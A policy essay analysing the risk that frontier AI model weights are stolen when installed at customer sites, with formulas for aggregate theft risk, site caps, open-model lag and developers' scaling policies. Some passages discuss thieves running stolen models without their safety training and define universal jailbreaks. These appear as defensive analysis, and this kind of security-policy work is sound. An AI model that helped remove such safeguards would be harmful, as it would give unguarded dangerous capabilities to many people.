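Let P be the aggregate risk before the new site joins, p the yearly risk at the new site, and H the harm from one theft. If the sites are independent, adding the site makes sense when

benefit per year > (1 − P) × p × H

The factor 1 − P is there because the new site changes the outcome only in a year when nobody steals the weights from anywhere else.

Suppose P is 2 percent, p is 0.2 percent, and a theft would cost the developer, its customers and the public $1 billion in total. The new site's expected harm is then about $2 million a year. If a theft would cost $10 billion, the expected harm is about $20 million a year, and few banks would gain that much from having the model in their own building.

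The benefit of installing a model on a customer's premises is the gain over the customer's next best option. Akbank has to keep its systems and data in Turkey, but that rule alone might let it use a model in a cloud provider's Turkish data center. The benefit of a copy in the bank's own building would then be only what it adds over the cloud option. Other customers have less choice. Infobae reports that Forlex told Amazon many Brazilian law firms need their clients' data to stay in the firms' own data centers.

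This test isn't enough on its own, because it gets easier to pass as the developer adds sites and a theft becomes likely even without the new one. The developer also needs a limit on the total risk of theft across all sites.

### What determines the harm from one theft?

The harm from theft depends first on what the model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, links several dangerous capabilities to how well a model's weights should be protected.

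| Capability | Protection against theft that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry |
|---|---|
| Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replacing the scarce experts that a team would need for novel weapons of this kind | Roughly SL4, depending on the likely attackers |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up the work of top research teams, for example in AI | Roughly SL4, with top-tier states among the attackers |

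The list has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although a stolen model that can break into networks could help its thief steal the next one.

A developer also has to judge the model as a thief would use it, without its safeguards. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, required testers to assume that theft was possible and to measure what a model could do without its safety training. It warned that further training would probably make the safeguards easy to remove. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists building models that resist such modification as an unsolved technical problem. The automated safety checks in AWS AI Factories only restrict people who use the licensed copy, so they don't help once a model is stolen.

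Anthropic's May 2025 argument for worrying less about theft is weaker when models are installed at customer sites. Anthropic reasoned that the danger from its models' weapons knowledge came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request, was a likelier cause of this than theft. It added that only a relatively small number of employees might be capable of stealing a model. But with copies at 50 banks, thousands of people who don't work for Anthropic may be near the weights. A thief who posts the weights online, as happened with LLaMA, also gives large numbers of people an unguarded model at once.

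### How soon do open models catch up?

A stolen model gives its thief an advantage only until anyone can download an equally capable one. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. AISI put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

These figures are rough guides to the harm a theft could do. Test scores can overstate the ability of an open model whose developer trained it for similar tests, and open models may lag further behind on the few tasks that matter most, such as designing a pathogen, than on most others. The lag could also grow if the developers of the best open models stopped publishing them.

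A simple calculation shows how the lag affects a thief's advantage. Suppose open models match a closed model L months after its release, the developer waits d months before installing it at customers' sites, and a theft is equally likely at any time in the 12 months after installation. The chance that a theft comes before open models catch up is (L − d)/12, and such a thief has on average (L − d)/2 months of advantage left. The average advantage from a theft is the product of the two, (L − d)²/24 months.

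| Lag of open models | No wait | Wait of 3 months | Wait of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 7 months | 2.04 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| 12 months | 6.0 | 3.4 | 1.5 |

If the lag is seven months instead of four, a theft does about three times as much harm by this measure. Waiting three months removes 94 percent of the harm if the lag is four months, but only 44 percent if it is 12. Waiting therefore gives weak protection to the capabilities that open developers find hard to copy.

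The calculation leaves out some of the harm. A thief can do permanent damage in a few months, and the developer may lose trade secrets that an equally capable open model would not reveal. The benefit of waiting also disappears if the customer gets every later version on the day of its release.

### How many sites fit under a ceiling?

Suppose someone has set a ceiling C on the yearly aggregate risk, and the developer's own systems already have a risk of p0. For independent sites with equal risk p, the number of sites N must satisfy

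(1 − p0)(1 − p)^N ≥ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and solving for N gives

N ≤ ln[(1 − C)/(1 − p0)] / ln(1 − p)

With an illustrative ceiling of 5 percent and a developer's risk of 2 percent, the numerator is ln(0.95/0.98), or −0.0311. If the site risk is 1 percent, the denominator is −0.01005, so N can be at most 3.09, which allows three sites. N is roughly the three percentage points left under the ceiling divided by the site risk.

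| Assumptions, with a 5 percent ceiling | Site risk 1% | Site risk 0.2% | Site risk 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's risk 2%, independent sites | 3 | 15 | 62 |
| Developer's risk 4%, independent sites | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Developer's risk 2%, plus a 1% yearly chance of theft through a shared flaw | 2 | 10 | 42 |
| Developer's risk 2%, plus a 3% yearly chance of theft through a shared flaw | 0 | 0 | 1 |

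Improving its own security may be the cheapest way for a developer to allow more customer sites. Reducing its own risk from 4 to 2 percent triples the number of sites it can have. In the last row, by contrast, a 3 percent chance that attackers get the weights through software common to all the sites uses up nearly the whole risk allowance, and better physical security at individual sites can't restore it.

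A real fleet would mix sites with different theft risks. One site at 1 percent uses about as much of the allowance as five at 0.2 percent or 20 at 0.05 percent. A developer that kept one customer at 1 percent could add ten more at 0.2 percent, for an aggregate risk of 4.9 percent, but an eleventh would exceed the ceiling.

The ceiling also needs a stated period. If the 5 percent covered three years instead of one, the developer's own risk alone would exceed it, at 5.9 percent, and no customer could have a copy.

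A bank with a recovery data center counts as two sites under these limits, and a group of ministries that shares one installation counts as one.

### Who would set the ceiling?

Someone other than the developer should estimate the site risk. The developer knows its own systems and signs the contracts, but it bears only part of the harm from a theft and earns money from each installation. If it persuaded itself that the site risk was 0.05 percent rather than 0.2 percent, the limit would rise from 15 sites to 62 with no improvement in security, and there is too little evidence to prove it wrong.

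Anthropic has not published a numerical limit on the acceptable chance of theft. Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. But the company thinks outside bodies would be the best judges of whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, preferably under national rules that are consistent across countries.

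A government could also see the total risk of theft across developers, which no single company controls. If five developers each kept to a 5 percent ceiling and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one of their models would be stolen in a year would be 22.6 percent.

The US government has already chosen who may use certain models. According to aicentral's *Held At The Door*, about 20 organizations could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 during its preview in June 2026, and the government approved each one. This followed an executive order of June 2 that gives the government up to 30 days of access to the most capable models before wide release. OpenAI objected to making the arrangement permanent, according to The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026). Inspecting server rooms is a different task, but an agency that approves users could learn to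 do it.

Whoever sets the ceiling will have to put a value on H, which people disagree about most. Suppose the public would tolerate an expected loss of $50 million a year. If a theft costs $1 billion, the ceiling on aggregate risk is 5 percent. If it costs $10 billion, the ceiling is 0.5 percent, which is below the developer's own risk of 2 percent, so no customer site could be allowed. Two experts who disagree about whether a stolen model could help start an epidemic may choose values of H that differ by far more than a factor of ten. A single ceiling for all models would therefore make little sense, since 5 percent might be too strict for Haiku but reckless for a model that can replace weapons scientists.

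### What do developers' own rules require?

Anthropic's May 2025 policy addressed copies held by other companies more directly than its current policy does. It required a set of protections called ASL-3 for a model that could help people with basic training make weapons. Anthropic had to document how such a model would meet the ASL-3 standards for security and for preventing misuse, even in a partner's environment with different safeguards.

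The security standard covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and some insiders. It left out states that target Anthropic specifically, and anyone who had lasting access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. All 14 administrators with full control at the imaginary bank would fall into the second group, so the bank could have met the standard without being able to stop any of them.

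Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had previously promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time. The version in force since July 2026 instead separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations to the industry. For models that could help create novel weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 but recommends roughly SL4 for the industry. It says it can't commit to the recommendations on its own, because a developer that paused might fall behind less careful competitors.

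The July version has no clause about weights in a partner's environment, but some of its general duties could cover them. The Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that describes how it protects its publicly deployed models, and it promises to report important changes in those protections.

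But Anthropic doesn't have to produce a new analysis between regular reports just because copies are installed at more sites. It must produce one when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. If it installed an existing model at 50 banks, the public might wait months for its assessment. A simple amendment would fix this by requiring a new analysis whenever the number of sites passes a stated figure.

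The policy also addresses the argument that open models will soon catch up anyway, a kind of reasoning Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis. If such reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the policy, must both approve the Risk Report.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of the security measures it planned for ASL-3, which suggests what a customer's site would have to match. Nobody would have permanent high-level access to the weights. An employee who needed access would have to give a reason, get a colleague's approval and use a hardware key. Anthropic would collect the logs centrally, plant fake weights as bait, sweep its premises for listening devices and hire people to try to break in. A cloud provider could do most of this for an enclosure it runs in a bank, but it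 would need the bank's permission to carry out break-in tests there.

According to the 2025 standard, a company would probably also need 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work in security. A law firm with 40 employees would need two to four, and that estimate is based on them protecting the model weights rather than the firm's email.

The products on sale include Opus and, in some regions, Fable, so they are not limited to harmless models. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Anthropic has since released more capable versions of Opus. Its security requirements for Amazon may be stricter than its public policy, but outsiders can't check.

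OpenAI took a more cautious position in public in late February 2026, when it agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified network. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reports that OpenAI would deploy the models only through the cloud, keep control of its safety software and involve its own security-cleared staff. OpenAI argued that this arrangement made its limits on use easier to enforce. Nine months later, AWS announced OpenAI models for customers' own data centers. The two decisions may be compatible, since AWS still runs the machines and the models may differ, but OpenAI should explain which of the Pentagon safeguards also apply in a bank's data center.

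OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, also have safety frameworks. As with Anthropic's, the important question is whether the standard for the developer's own data centers applies to copies at customer sites too. Google's case is the hardest, because it sells Gemini for disconnected systems that it can't monitor from outside.

### Do US export rules restrict copies abroad?

The US Commerce Department issued a rule in January 2025 that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most capable closed models. In May 2025, before most of it took effect, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. Sanctions and other export controls on particular countries and customers may still limit what a developer can install abroad at the end of 2026, and the government can act against a single model at short notice.

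In June 2026, the department ordered Anthropic to disable access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, The National reports. Anthropic complied but said the department had cited only a vague risk. At least 100 executives, security experts and academics wrote to the government to express concern. By December, AWS was offering Fable on customers' premises in some regions, so the restriction had presumably ended for at least some customers. It is unclear whether any of those regions are abroad.

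The order concerned access to the models rather than exports of weights, but it would have been much harder to carry out with copies in customers' buildings. In the cloud, Anthropic could block accounts. For a connected copy at a bank in Istanbul, it would have had to revoke the keys, which might have shut down the bank's customer service. A bank in New York would have had to check the nationality of every employee who used the model, and possibly of every administrator who could reach it. If a ministry abroad had a disconnected copy, Anthropic could have done little more than ask it to stop using the model.

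Before installing a model, a developer needs to know whether it could switch off the site on its government's orders. A disconnected site can't be switched off remotely, so the machine needs a built-in expiry date that is soon enough for the shutdown to be useful. The customer will see this feature as a threat, because a foreign government could use it to turn off a public service.

### Would refusal send customers to open models?

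Supporters of on-premises deployment can argue that customers will run some model in their own buildings whatever the developers of closed models decide. Infobae, citing TechCrunch, reports that more and more companies are adopting open models they can run on their own equipment. GitLab (2026), which sells software for programmers, calls open models the "only viable path" for fully isolated customers. Its product supports models from Mistral and from the Chinese developers of GLM, Kimi and MiniMax.

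GitLab's claim is too strong. Google sells Gemini for disconnected networks, and AWS says its AI Factories are meant for government work at all classification levels, according to Verdict's *AWS introduces AI Factories for on-premises AI infrastructure*. But open models are a practical alternative. *OpenAI's open-source models available on IBM watsonx.ai*, by Ruiz and Patel, describes an OpenAI model with 117 billion weights that runs on a single Nvidia H100 and that companies may use commercially without restriction. The model has no content filters, so each company has to add its own.

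If a developer refuses to install its closed model at a bank and the bank uses an open one instead, there is no closed model in the building to steal. The bank may get worse answers and fewer safeguards, but using an unfiltered model to answer customers' questions poses little danger to the public. The main losses from refusal are therefore the customer's convenience and the developer's revenue, and both are easier to accept than the theft of a dangerous model. Refusal does wider harm if many customers switch, because their money and attention could help open models catch up sooner.

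Public services have a stronger case for on-premises models. A field hospital or a naval ship may lose its connection when it most needs the model. A ministry may also have good reason to avoid both a foreign cloud and a model trained by a rival state's companies. An open model a few months behind the best may still be good enough for these customers, and the developer should check whether it is before installing a more dangerous one. For example, a ministry that only summarizes documents doesn't need a model that can find new flaws in software.

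OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon suggests that secrecy alone doesn't require a copy of the model in every building, since even a classified network can have its own cloud. Customers who can't use any remote service, and whose needs an open model can't meet, may be few enough to serve under a strict limit on the number of sites.

### Five rules for admitting models and sites

Each rule reduces a different part of the expected harm, so a developer can combine them.

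| Rule | What it reduces |
|---|---|
| No on-premises copies above a capability threshold | The harm from one theft |
| Older or smaller models only | The harm from one theft |
| A minimum security level for each site | The site risk |
| A cap on the number of sites | The number of chances to steal |
| Provider-run enclosures only | The site risk, mainly from the customer's own staff |

One option is to allow no copies of models above a capability threshold on customer premises. This rule suits models for which a single theft could be catastrophic, because it doesn't depend on estimates of site risk. Under a rule that does, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten could lead to the model being installed at a site that should never have had it.

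It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, as Anthropic found with Opus 4.6. A developer can deal with this by refusing to install a model on customer premises when in doubt. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it couldn't show that the model was below it. Defense agencies will object that they have both the best security and the greatest need for the strongest models. An exception for a few sites built to SL4 would meet that objection without allowing these models at every bank.

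Vendors could allow only older or smaller models on customer premises. Mistral's leaked model did the company little damage because it was already out of date. A waiting period before a model is installed is also easy to enforce, since anyone can check its release date.

But if the developer waits until open models have caught up, customers can download one of those instead, so the rule works commercially only if the wait is shorter than the lag. A shorter wait may be enough. If open models lag by four months, waiting three removes most of the thief's advantage and still leaves the customer a month ahead of open models.

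Small size is a less reliable sign of low risk than age. aicentral reports that OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models as High risk for both cyber and biological capabilities, including Luna, the cheap version for large volumes of simple work. A developer should test each small model without its safeguards before deciding that it is safe to install.

A published minimum security level for each site specifies what customers need to build and keeps out the least secure sites, which contribute far more than their share of the risk in a small fleet. It also lets a careful customer show that its security spending met the standard.

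However, a certificate only describes a site on the day of the inspection, and attackers improve, so certificates should expire. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to reapprove its ASL-3 protections at least once a year, with audits and independent experts who tried to break in. A developer could require the same of its customers and stop renewing the keys of any site that failed. Even if every site passed, the total risk would grow with each one. If the risk at each site were 0.2 percent, adding a sixteenth site would push the total above the ceiling in the example above.

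Only a cap on the number of sites directly limits the fleet's growth, and it works even if the developer can't tell which sites are secure. It is also the simplest rule for an outsider to check, provided the developer reports how many buildings hold the model rather than how many contracts it has signed.

The right limit could be three sites or 62, depending on a figure nobody has measured, so any number will look arbitrary. A developer can start with the lower number and raise it as inspections and attempted break-ins provide evidence. A cap may also favor rich customers who apply early over a hospital that applies late. Reserving places for services that can't use a remote model would help, as would shared installations, which AWS already allows.

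Developers could allow their models on customer premises only in enclosures run by a cloud provider. The customer's administrators would then never need access to the weights, and the developer could still deliver patches, watch for intrusions and revoke keys. This would change little for most businesses, because many lack the engineers to run such machines themselves.

The drawback is that one provider's staff, software and chips then protect every site, so one flaw can expose them all. Part of this risk already exists, because the provider holds the weights in its cloud and an attacker who defeats its protections there doesn't need a customer site. Customer sites add the risk of physical attack, which is easier in a bank's basement than in a guarded cloud data center. The enclosure therefore needs its own lock and guards. The provider should also be able to cut off one country's sites without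 shutting down the rest.

The capability threshold should be applied first, because no combination of the other rules makes a site safe enough for a model whose theft would be catastrophic. For models below the threshold, provider-run enclosures and yearly inspections reduce the risk at each site, and the remaining risk determines the cap. If a developer starting under the 5 percent ceiling believes its site risk is 0.2 percent but it could be 1 percent, the developer should install three copies rather than the 15 that the lower estimate would allow.
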